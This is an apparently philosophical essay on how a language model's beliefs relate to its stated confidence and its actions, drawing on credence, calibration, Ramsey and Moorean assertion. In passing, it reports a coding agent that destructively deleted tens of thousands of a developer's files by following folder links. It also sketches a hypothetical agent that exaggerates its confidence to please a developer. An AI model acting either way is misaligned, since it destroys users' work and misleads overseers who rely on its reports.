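# Whether a Language Model's Beliefs Are Fixed by What It Does or by What It Says

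## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers connect these models to files, command lines and web browsers. A model that uses such connections to work through a task, choosing one step after another, is called an agent. People who study or run these systems often talk about what a model believes. Their evidence is what the model says and what it does, and the two sometimes conflict. Experiments can partly answer which of them, if either, determines what the model believes, but the answer also depends on a much older question about what beliefs are.

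A developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent finds a folder that looks like a leftover duplicate of a project. The developer asks how likely it is that the folder is an unused copy. The agent answers 90%, but then declines to delete the folder. Does the agent believe that it is unused?

Someone might say that the agent obviously believes the folder is unused, since it just said so, and that it left the folder alone out of ordinary caution. Someone else might say that the agent can't be very sure the folder is unused if it won't delete it. Or the 90% may have been plausible-looking text with no connection to the agent's later choice.

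There would be at least some reason for caution. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was clearing out a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files, and it followed them. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 belonged to the clean-up.

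### Belief, credence and suspended judgement

Philosophers use the word "belief" to mean, roughly, taking something to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Belief in this sense is ordinary and needn't involve reflection. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads. A person believes a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, such as that the folder is an unused copy. Outright belief is simply believing a proposition, as opposed to holding it probable to some degree.

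Credence comes in degrees, from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), gives the example of believing both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with a credence of about 0.9999 in the sum and only about 0.9 in the weather. A common interpretation of credence uses betting. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that the folder is unused should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the folder turns out to be unused and nothing otherwise.

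Whether someone believes something outright does not depend only on how high their credence in it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999.

A person who has considered a proposition and neither believes nor disbelieves it is usually said to suspend judgement on it. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that this definition is too weak, because someone who starts wondering about a question and is interrupted has merely stopped thinking about it. Friedman holds that suspension involves its own attitude of settled indecision, which leaves room for favouring one side. An agent could then lean heavily towards "unused" and still be undecided.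 An experiment that records only answers and refusals can't distinguish this attitude from a mere lack of belief and disbelief, so the looser definition has to suffice for most purposes. A system abstains when it declines to answer and the rules allow it to, which may or may not express suspended judgement.

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Salt in a dry jar, for example, is still disposed to dissolve in water. Likewise, an agent's action disposition includes both its refusal to delete the folder and what it would have done if there had been a backup, if the developer had insisted, or if the folder had held only old screenshots.

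Decision theorists use expected utility to get from credence to choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Under the theory, one should choose the act that has the highest expected utility. A model can therefore have a sincere credence of 0.9 and still leave the folder alone, if a wrong deletion would be bad enough.

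### What a model gives an observer

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model's output probabilities become text. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Given the question "Who directed Fight Club?", it may assign a high probability to "David". The software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "Fincher" now has a good chance. The answer that a user reads is one random draw from this process, so the same question can produce a different answer next time.

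The user has some control over the lottery. If *x_k* is the score of token *k*, its probability is

*p_k* = exp(*x_k* / *T*) / Σ_i exp(*x_i* / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play and that at *T* = 1 they get 75% and 25%. At *T* = 0.5 the very same scores give 90% and 10%, and at *T* = 2 about 63% and 37%. Nothing inside the model has changed.

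An agent also acts by generating text. The model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a command, such as deleting a folder, and ordinary software around the model carries out the command. So the 90% and the decision to leave the folder alone both come from sampled tokens. They differ in what prompted them and in what happens afterwards.

### Three ways of getting a credence from a model

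The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer, a number or phrase, is its stated confidence. Asking takes little effort and works on models whose internals outsiders can't access, but the answer depends on the wording of the question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held a set of trivia answers fixed and asked for the confidence scores again with equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, enough to flip 4% to 9% of decisions made with a cut-off of 0.8.

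Another method uses token probabilities instead of the reply. An observer asks a yes-or-no question and looks up the probability the model assigns to "yes". Keeling and Street show how hard it is to get from these probabilities, which attach to tokens, to credences, which attach to propositions. Suppose the question is whether the folder is an unused copy, and the model assigns 0.60 to "Yes", 0.12 to "yes", 0.08 to "No", 0.15 to "probably" and the remaining 0.05 to irrelevant tokens. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.60, and adding "yes" gives 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by the total for all the yes and no tokens, 0.80, gives 0.90. This last figure leaves out "probably", which is surely informative.

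The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and measured the token probability of each answer in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, its credence that Fincher directed the film is supposedly about 0.95. Temperature distorts the count, for the reason already given. Keeling and Street think that sampling at the temperature used in training, with no tokens excluded, would remove the distortion, but they add that nobody has explained why the frequencies should track a credence. Meyer and colleagues point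 to a different weakness. They drew three further answers per question, and for four of one model's nine errors, all three agreed with the wrong answer. This is a defect in a guide to the truth, but it may not be one in a guide to credence, since people are often sure of things that are false.

Researchers can also combine the methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a procedure that stops the model after it writes the "0." of a confidence figure, then averages the ten digits that could follow, weighting each by its token probability.

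If all of these measured one underlying quantity, they should agree fairly well. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared them in five small Qwen2.5 models and found that raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with agreement among samples or with signals read from inside the network. They also ran a test close to the folder case. In one prompt the model gave its confidence from 0 to 100. In another it could answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer, losing 2 for a wrong one and scoring 0 for a pass. At a credence of 0.9, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, so a model maximizing its expected score should answer. When stated confidence was 90 or higher, the models passed 26.8% of the time. But 13,121 of the 15,000 responses were in that range. Stated confidence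 that is nearly always 90 or more carries little information, so it's hard to interpret a conflict between it and the choice to pass.

### Calibration

The standard test of a confidence figure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. An agent is well calibrated if, of all the folders it calls unused with 90% confidence, about 90% are unused. Calibration is measured over many judgements because a single folder is either unused or it isn't, and that one result can't show whether 90% was the right number.

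Current evidence suggests that models are somewhat overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and tended to be underconfident on easy ones.

Calibration doesn't settle whether a figure the model reports is its real credence. Calibration compares reports with the world, while the puzzle about the folder concerns the relation between a report and a choice. Someone who sincerely reports a credence of 0.9, and acts on it every time, may be right only half the time. That person is badly calibrated, but 0.9 is still their real credence.

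Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, has what may be an example. Models played a chess variant in which the winner is whoever captures the opponent's secret royal piece, and each turn they gave both a move and a set of probabilities for where that piece was. One Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of 0.5 or more, and was right once. The calibration is dreadful, yet the captures are what one would expect from a player who took those probabilities seriously. (They may also have had other motives. Chess offers plenty of reasons to take a piece.)

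The opposite combination is just as possible. The coding agent's developers could train it to report probabilities that fit the historical record of folders almost perfectly, and separately give it a rule never to delete anything without confirmation. Its 90% would then be an excellent estimate, but the agent would act the same way if the estimate were 40%. Keeling and Street cite a related worry from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, that a model could achieve calibration simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

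Confidence figures can be well calibrated while barely distinguishing one case from another. A forecaster who gives the average yearly chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days will be wet. On 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found a smaller calibration error for stated confidence (0.037) than for agreement among samples (0.070). But the stated figures, after adjustment, mostly stayed close to the overall success rate. Agreement among samples scored about twice as high on resolution, which measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

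### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about the folder tend to run together what belief is, what counts as evidence of it, and how much credence it takes.

Philosophers disagree about what belief is. Some think that believing the folder is unused just is being disposed to act and react as though it were, while others think such behaviour is an outward sign of something else. They disagree similarly about credence. Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist reading, on which credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour, from a behaviourist one, on which they are constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's pattern of choices. They think researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean the mentalist kind, and in 2024 they judged that such states plausibly exist but that the evidence was inconclusive. So the agent may have no credence, of 0.9 or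 any other value, to report in its answer.

What belief is and what counts as evidence of it are separate questions. A doctor treats a cough as evidence of an infection without supposing that the cough is the infection. Similarly, someone could think belief is an inner state and still regard choices as the best guide to it. Someone else could think belief is a pattern of behaviour and still rely on a model's answers, because they are easy to collect and may predict the pattern well enough.

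A model's choices need interpreting too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's decision into a belief about its situation, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. A bad move can come from a fault in any of the three. In three cases the paper describes, a model moving through a simple grid walked into a wall although, when queried separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases are little evidence of how common this is, but they show that an observer who inferred the belief from the move alone could be wrong.

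Observers can agree that the agent's credence is 0.9, and agree on how they found out, but still disagree about whether it believes the folder is unused. Jackson surveys several views of how belief relates to credence. Some philosophers identify belief with a credence of 1, which would mean the agent doesn't believe the folder is unused. Others set a threshold below 1, so 0.9 is enough if the threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95. Some let the threshold vary with the context or the stakes. Others deny that belief reduces to any level of credence.

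Not everyone agrees that a refusal to act counts against belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Michael Bratman's example of a person who believes a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing because so much depends on it. In Bratman's terms, the person does not accept that the ladder is stable until they have checked it. Similarly, the coding agent might believe that the folder is unused without yet accepting this as a basis for deleting it.

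## Belief as a disposition to act

A line of philosophers going back to the nineteenth century has treated believing something as very nearly the same as relying on it. If the two were the same, no one could believe that a ladder is stable before relying on it. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the view to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that "belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Hume had treated a belief as an especially vivid idea that a person could find by looking inward, but Bain defined it by what the person was prepared to do. Charles Sanders Peirce, who built his pragmatist philosophy partly on Bain's definition, stressed that the actions need never happen. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous may never encounter a fire, but would jump back if one broke out beside them.

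If Bain and Peirce were right, the coding agent's refusal to delete the folder is part of the pattern that makes up the belief, or part of the reason to deny that the agent has the belief, rather than just a clue to what it believes.

### Ramsey's measurement of credence

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, applied this idea to degrees of belief in "Truth and Probability", an essay that appeared in 1931, a year after Ramsey's death. Ramsey described the degree of a belief, vaguely by his own admission, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, shows how a bet turns this into a number. Take the $1 ticket again, now for any proposition *p*. Under expected utility theory, its utility to the holder is

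*U*(ticket) = *P*(*p*) · *U*($1) + (1 − *P*(*p*)) · *U*($0)

where *P*(*p*) is the holder's credence in *p*. Rearranging gives

*P*(*p*) = (*U*(ticket) − *U*($0)) / (*U*($1) − *U*($0))

The credence is how far up the ticket's utility lies on the scale from the utility of nothing to the utility of a dollar. If it lies two thirds of the way up, the credence is 2/3.

Paying up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true shows a credence of 0.9 only if each extra cent adds the same utility, which is often not the case. Someone who needs $1 for the last bus home may refuse to sell the ticket for 90 cents even though they think it will probably lose. Ramsey therefore needed a scale of utility that didn't depend on already knowing anyone's credences.

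In rough outline, the method starts with a woman who prefers a day at the sea to a new book and doesn't care how a certain coin lands. An observer offers her a choice of gambles: the sea on heads and the book on tails, or the book on heads and the sea on tails. If she has no preference, her credence in heads must be 0.5. The observer then looks for another prize, such as a concert, that she finds exactly as good as either gamble. The concert's utility is then halfway between those of the book and the sea. Repeating the procedure with the concert and the sea finds a prize three-quarters of the way up from the book to the sea, and the observer can continue until the scale is fine enough. Now the observer offers her the sea if the folder is unused and the book if it isn't. If she finds this gamble exactly as good as the three-quarter prize, her credence that the folder is unused is 0.75.

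The coin matters here because its landing heads is, in Ramsey's term, ethically neutral: it makes no difference in itself to how good things are for her. (Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a version of the measurement that does without such propositions.)

Ramsey wrote of credences as causes of preferences. A cause is distinct from its effect, so Elliott thinks it is a misreading to say that for Ramsey a credence simply is a readiness to bet. On Elliott's reading, Ramsey links the strength of a credence to action, so that a credence of 0.9 differs from one of 0.4 in how heavily it weighs in a rational person's choices. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

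Ramsey had a separate account of outright belief. A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a kind of caterpillar stops eating them. This is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a good meal. Ramsey was willing to say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, because its behaviour is useful exactly when they are. Engel points out that this method can't identify partial beliefs. Someone who is 50% sure that a distant bar makes a good caipirinha may stay at the hotel to save energy. Staying in saves energy whatever the bar serves, so the 50% can't be inferred from the action's success.

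### Acting as if the folder were unused

In 1932 Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, defined believing *p* as being disposed to act as if *p* were true. H. H. Price, in the lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, found this harder to understand than it looks. A natural way to explain acting as if it were going to rain is acting like someone who believes it is going to rain, for example by taking an umbrella, but this makes the definition of belief circular.

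Price also thought that the believer must have considered the proposition at least sometimes. For a long time people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them. They can't have believed it, since nobody yet had the concept of a vitamin.

Robert Stalnaker's version avoids the immediate circularity by bringing in desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his 1984 formulation, in which believing *p* is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if *p* and all one's other beliefs were true. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but leave it at home if they want to dance in the rain. Engel recalls a similar example from Gilbert Ryle. Most people who believe that the ice on a lake is thin will stay off it and warn children away, but someone who wants an enemy dead might recommend that the enemy walk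 across it.

A drawback is that Stalnaker also explains desire in terms of belief. To want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This circularity needn't be a flaw, since two equations can contain the same two unknowns and still be solved, but an observer will need more than one choice to work out both what someone believes and what they want.

Engel's most serious objection to Braithwaite is that people often act as if something were true without believing it, as liars and actors do. A model playing a character does something that at least looks similar. Engel thinks that a wider definition of belief, which also counts the person's inferences and other mental states, answers some objections to Braithwaite but not this one. Engel also thinks that some beliefs involve, besides a disposition to act, a commitment to the truth of a proposition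 the person has explicitly considered. An actor who shrinks from a stage pistol has not committed himself to the truth of the claim that it is loaded.

### High credence plus willingness to act

One way to connect outright belief with both credence and action is to require both:

S believes *p* if and only if S's credence in *p* is high and S is willing to act on *p*.

Here, being willing to act on *p* in a choice means being willing to take the option that would be best for S if *p* were true.

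Neither willingness to act on a proposition nor confidence in it would be enough for belief on its own. When a smoke alarm sounds, people leave the building as they would if they knew there was a fire, but most of them think a fire is unlikely and so don't believe there is one. The owner of the lottery ticket is nearly certain that it will lose but won't throw it away. The combined view therefore implies that they don't believe it will lose, which fits the common intuition. The ladder case is harder for the combined view, which implies that the person who stops to check the ladder doesn't yet believe it is stable. Bratman would deny this.

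On Ramsey's account, willingness to act cannot be a further requirement. Once S has a credence of 0.9 and a set of utilities, expected utility theory already determines what S should do, and a credence counts as 0.9 rather than 0.4 because of how it affects such choices. The combined view treats willingness to act as an addition to a credence that can be identified separately. Two agents with the same credence can differ in their willingness to act only if something else differs, and the obvious candidate is what they want.

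Suppose freeing the disk space is worth 1 to the agent and deleting a folder still in use is worth −*L*. If the agent's credence that the folder is unused is 0.9, deleting it has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1*L*, which is positive when *L* is below 9. An agent for which *L* is 8 deletes the folder and therefore counts as believing that it is unused, while an agent for which *L* is 10 leaves it alone and doesn't count as believing this, even though both have seen the same files and have the same credence. People who think belief should depend only on evidence will find this hard to accept.

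The formula is also vague about which actions S must be willing to take. If S has to act on *p* at any stakes, hardly anyone believes anything, since few people would bet their lives against a penny on where they left their keys. If one action is enough, almost any high credence counts as belief, because the coding agent would presumably delete the folder if there were a perfect backup. Peirce was closer to the first reading. He wrote in 1898 that "full belief is willingness to act upon the proposition in vital crises", and that willingness to act on it in small matters is only opinion. By that standard, an agent that would delete old screenshots at 90% confidence, but not somebody's project, only has the opinion that the folder is unused. Another option is to consider only the choice S now faces. Brian Weatherson, as well as Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, have given more careful accounts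 of how belief bears on such a choice.

### What choices leave open

A choice depends on both credences and utilities, and a single choice doesn't reveal how much each contributed. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a café voucher if it rains and getting one if it stays dry. If the voucher is worth the same to them in either weather, their credence in rain is 0.5. But if the café has only outdoor tables and the voucher is worth three times as much to them on a dry day, the same indifference fits a credence of 0.75 in rain, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

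The refusal to delete the folder is just as ambiguous. It fits a credence of 0.9 if *L* is more than 9, and a credence of 0.4 if *L* is more than about 0.67. Experiments have the same problem. The small Qwen models that passed despite their high stated confidence would have been right to pass at a credence of 0.9 if they treated a wrong answer as a loss of more than 9 points instead of the 2 in the rules.

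Ramsey's coin is meant to prevent this, since the coin doesn't affect how good the prizes are. It works well for building the scale, but the observer still has to find out where a voucher falls on that scale in the rain and in the dry. That would take gambles with the weather as part of the prize, and the observer can't control the weather. Leonard Savage, who developed Ramsey's approach in the 1950s, assumed that people have preferences over every possible pairing of circumstances with outcomes, including an act that yields a picnic in sunshine if it rains. Elliott notes that this assumption has been widely criticized. An observer could ask the person how much better a voucher is on a dry day, but the point of using bets was to avoid relying on what people say.

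In practice, observing more of the agent's choices usually helps identify the right explanation. If the agent also refuses to delete folders that are obviously rubbish, a great fear of mistakes or a blanket rule explains its behavior better than a low credence about this particular folder. Formal tests on models vary the choices in this way to check whether one set of beliefs can explain everything a model does.

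Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more radical problem in 2007. They imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but who is indifferent among all things. The monk has credences but no preference between the two sides of a bet. They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that defines credence in terms of preference can be right.

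Elliott extends the case to two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences but no preferences. On nearly every decision theory, they will be indifferent between exactly the same options, so an observer can't tell from their preferences which monk has which credences. Some people reply that such a monk is impossible, since anyone would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott doesn't think this reply helps much, because even when agents do have preferences, the usual theories allow some patterns of preference to fit more than one set of credences.

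But the example of the monks refutes only the claim that an agent's actual preferences at a given moment always settle its credences, and Elliott doubts that many people ever held it. Ramsey's and Savage's methods were for agents with rich and orderly preferences, which the monks lack. For agents without such preferences, an observer can use other evidence. David Lewis proposed that the right assignment of credences and desires should make the agent's behaviour reasonable, and that the credences should also be reasonable given the evidence the agent has encountered during its life. If Zee has studied a map of the valley and a prankster has told Zed that the mountain is K2, an observer following Lewis can assign them different credences without offering either a bet.

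A dispositional theorist can also point out that the monk *would* bet on Everest if he came to care about money, much as salt in a dry jar would dissolve in water. This seems right in many cases, but it depends on the monk's opinion staying the same once he cares about money. Engel mentions philosophers' discussions of a glass that is fragile until something strikes it and then stops being fragile. A monk who came to care about money might likewise change his mind about the mountain. This is a practical worry with language models, because offering a model a bet means adding text to its input, and an opinion about the folder that appears after the offer may not have been there before.

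### Wider patterns of belief

In a later lecture on the dispositional analysis, Price observed that acting as if *p* were true amounts to using *p* as a premise in practical reasoning, and asked why only practical reasoning should count. People also draw theoretical conclusions from their beliefs.

Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarize, is much broader. Believing *p* means having a pattern of dispositions of several kinds. Some are behavioural, such as answering "yes" when asked whether the folder is unused. Some are cognitive, such as concluding that nothing will break when the folder is gone. The rest are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on finding that somebody edited a file in the folder this morning. Something with only part of the pattern is an in-between case, and it would be misleading to say flatly either that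 it believes *p* or that it doesn't.

This seems to me a sensible verdict on many human cases, and it is fairly informative about the folder. The agent says that the folder is probably unused, and perhaps counts its size as recoverable space, but won't delete it. Anyone who knows all this knows what the agent will do in a range of situations, and may learn nothing more by insisting on a yes or a no. The account doesn't provide a way to weigh the parts of the pattern against each other. People who care about deletions will give most weight to the refusal, while those who want a second opinion on the folder will care more about the answer.

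Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. A good interpretation shows the behaviour, including speech, to be rational and makes it predictable. One objection is that this standard is too generous, because we can predict a thermostat's behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is now 18. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's reply that such an interpretation counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The thermostat fails this test because its wiring diagram explains its behaviour at least as well.

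On this approach, we decide what the agent believes about the folder by finding the explanation that best fits its behavior over many cases. Three explanations fit the one case the developer has seen, but a few more cases would distinguish them. If the agent thinks the folder is probably unused and is very averse to losing files, it would give high figures for junk and low figures for live projects, and it would become willing to delete once there was a backup. If it produces "90%" whatever it finds, it would give the same figure for a live project. If it has a fixed rule against deletion, it would refuse even with a backup.

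### From language models to agents

A language model on its own only continues text, which gives an interpreter little behavior from which to infer its beliefs. People, by contrast, can show what they think of a company's prospects by investing in it. The model may be the closest thing to Eriksson and Hájek's monk, who has beliefs but no preferences, since it has a great deal of information and no evident stake in any of it. One could reply that it has a stake in predicting the next word, but it's unclear whether that is a desire or just a description of how the developers trained it.

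Schwitzgebel's kind of account still applies in a reduced form. One can check whether the model gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question, keeps it under pressure, and uses it when a different question depends on it. A model that says Paris is the capital of France, and then recommends Nice to a tourist who wants to avoid the capital, has the behavioural dispositions and some of the cognitive ones. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a system with those dispositions but no conscious experience would be a borderline believer by Schwitzgebel's standards. Accounts that leave out experience, like Stalnaker's, can more readily count such a system as a believer.

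Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make their main case for language agents, which wrap a model in a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. Their leading example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program stores all of a character's observations as sentences in a memory file. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the character can revise as things happen. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do there and worked their suggestions into the plan. These conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party.

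Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the best candidate for a language agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in its memory file with *p* as its content. The sentence counts as a belief because of how the rest of the system uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar imaginary robot, which stores a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O and can act like someone who believes this because it retrieves the sentence when needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs on every viable account of belief in terms of behavioural and cognitive dispositions, and on every viable form of interpretationism.

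I think this is plausible for Smallville's party planner, but a sentence in a memory file is not necessarily a belief. A coding agent's notes could include "the folder is an unused copy" while the model ignores it, and then the dispositions that are supposed to make it a belief are missing. The grid-walking models that correctly reported a wall and then walked into it show that information can be available to a system without guiding its next step. Much of what an agent takes for granted also never appears in its notes, such as the fact that deleted files are hard to get back.

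Giving a model tools helps answer the objection that its only behaviour is text, because an observer then has a much wider range of behaviour to interpret, and the success of that behaviour depends on the facts. A tool call is still a string of tokens, but a human action is also just a muscle contraction if described narrowly enough. The chicken's behaviour was revealing because it succeeded under one condition and not under another. Similarly, a command to delete the folder frees disk space for the developer if the folder is unused, but destroys a project if it isn't. Tools don't guarantee that the agent chooses its commands with those consequences in view, since it might be imitating the way programmers in its training data tidy up.

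### Is answering a kind of acting?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count verbal behaviour as action, and it is hard to see how a dispositional theorist could disagree. A model's statements have consequences. If it tells a developer that a folder is unused, the developer may delete it.

Like other acts, an answer depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it thinks. Suppose a developer scores the agent's confidence figures. If the agent reports *r*, it incurs a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the folder turns out to be unused and *r*² if it doesn't. With a credence of *c*, its expected penalty is

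*c*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*)*r*²

which is smallest when *r* = *c*. An agent that cares only about this penalty does best by reporting its real credence. At a credence of 0.6, reporting 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.9 has one of 0.33. But suppose the developer likes confident answers, and that the agent values the developer's approval at 0.1 whenever it reports 0.9 or more. The net cost of reporting 0.9 is now 0.23, so the agent does better to exaggerate. An observer who sees only the 0.9 can't tell whether it comes from a high credence or from a wish to please.

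So the difficulty of separating belief from desire arises for words as well as deeds. The proverb that actions speak louder than words, which Price connects with Braithwaite's analysis, is still often good advice, because there is usually little at stake in talk. A confident answer may be well received whether or not it is true, especially if nobody checks, whereas deleting a live project rarely is. But this difference depends on the stakes, which can be higher for words. An answer to a surgeon in the middle of an operation may matter a great deal, while a deletion in a test environment that the agent recognizes as fake may have no consequences for the agent.

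Counting answers as actions also affects the combined view. An agent that tells the developer "It's unused, go ahead and delete it" is acting on the proposition that the folder is unused, even if it would never run the command itself. Whether it counts as willing to act depends on whether advising is one of the actions that matter. The answer "90%" is harder to classify. Elliott stresses that the strength of a belief is not part of what one believes. Someone can be confident of never becoming a karaoke champion without having any thoughts about probabilities. An agent that reports 90% may be expressing a credence of 0.9 that the folder is unused. Or it may believe outright that the probability is 90%, perhaps because it has read that nine in ten folders with such names are leftovers. That belief may not affect how it treats this particular folder.

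Price argued that if a belief is a disposition, people learn what they believe much as they learn that they are timid, by generalizing from how they behave. Other people can learn it the same way, so the believer has no special advantage. On the older view, which Bain and Peirce rejected, people find out how confident they are by considering a proposition and noticing how it strikes them. On Price's account, an agent asked about the folder would in effect be predicting its own conduct. It could sincerely answer 90%, then refuse to delete the folder a minute later, and it would have been wrong about itself.

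## What a model's stated answers can show

On Price's account, an agent can sincerely misreport its own beliefs. But a person's sincere statement is normally very good evidence of what they believe. If a colleague says that the folder is unused, a listener may wonder whether that is true but will seldom doubt that the colleague believes it. Whether an observer can treat a language model's answers the same way depends partly on why people's sincere statements are such good evidence of their beliefs.

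### Assertion and Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The usual example now is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence isn't a contradiction, because it often rains without somebody believing it. Anyone can say so about a friend, or about themselves yesterday. The sentence becomes absurd when speakers sincerely say it about themselves in the present tense.

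Moore's explanation was that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half implied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion gives a similar proposal from Max Black and Donald Davidson, that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. Liars do this too, which is why lies work. An actor speaking lines doesn't represent himself as believing them, at least not in the relevant sense, because nobody expects the audience to think that he believes them.

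Asserting something implies that one believes it, and many philosophers trace this implication to a rule. According to the belief norm, one must assert something only if one believes it. Timothy Williamson defends a stricter knowledge norm, on which one must assert only what one knows. Part of the evidence for the knowledge norm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, is that "How do you know?" is a fair response to most assertions, even when the speaker hasn't mentioned knowing, and someone who can't answer will often retreat to "I think so". Since knowing something involves believing it, speakers who follow either norm assert only what they believe.

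Jennifer Lackey's looser norm requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe. A nervous flyer who has studied the accident statistics might properly tell a child that flying is safe, despite being too frightened to believe it.

Such cases are rare. Assertion is good evidence of belief in people because most people follow some rule of this kind most of the time, and because listeners hold them to account when they don't. A language model learned to make assertions from text whose writers were mostly following the rule, but it could have done so without learning to follow the rule itself.

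### What models make of Moorean sentences

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models at least understand the rule. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven publicly downloadable models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They turned each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", into three sentences: a Moorean one ending "but I don't believe that", a harmless one ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense.

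Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. No model family accepted reworded versions more often than the original, so the models weren't just matching a familiar string of words. They also responded to what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read out a line from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense because reading a line aloud isn't asserting it. In this classroom setting, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, while acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points.

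Zheng and colleagues then asked whether models make these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether she was asserting anything. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, it read a sentence and rated how likely she was to be in each situation. If a model interprets a sentence by considering who would say it, it shouldn't judge that Robin is in a situation where, by its own ratings, she would never say that sentence.

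In one situation, a woman on a glass skywalk has seen good evidence that it is safe but is too afraid to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, as the belief norm recommends, and would not say the Moorean sentence "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when the same models read that sentence, they thought the speaker might well be in this situation. With reasoning switched on, mismatches of this kind occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where a model had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family.

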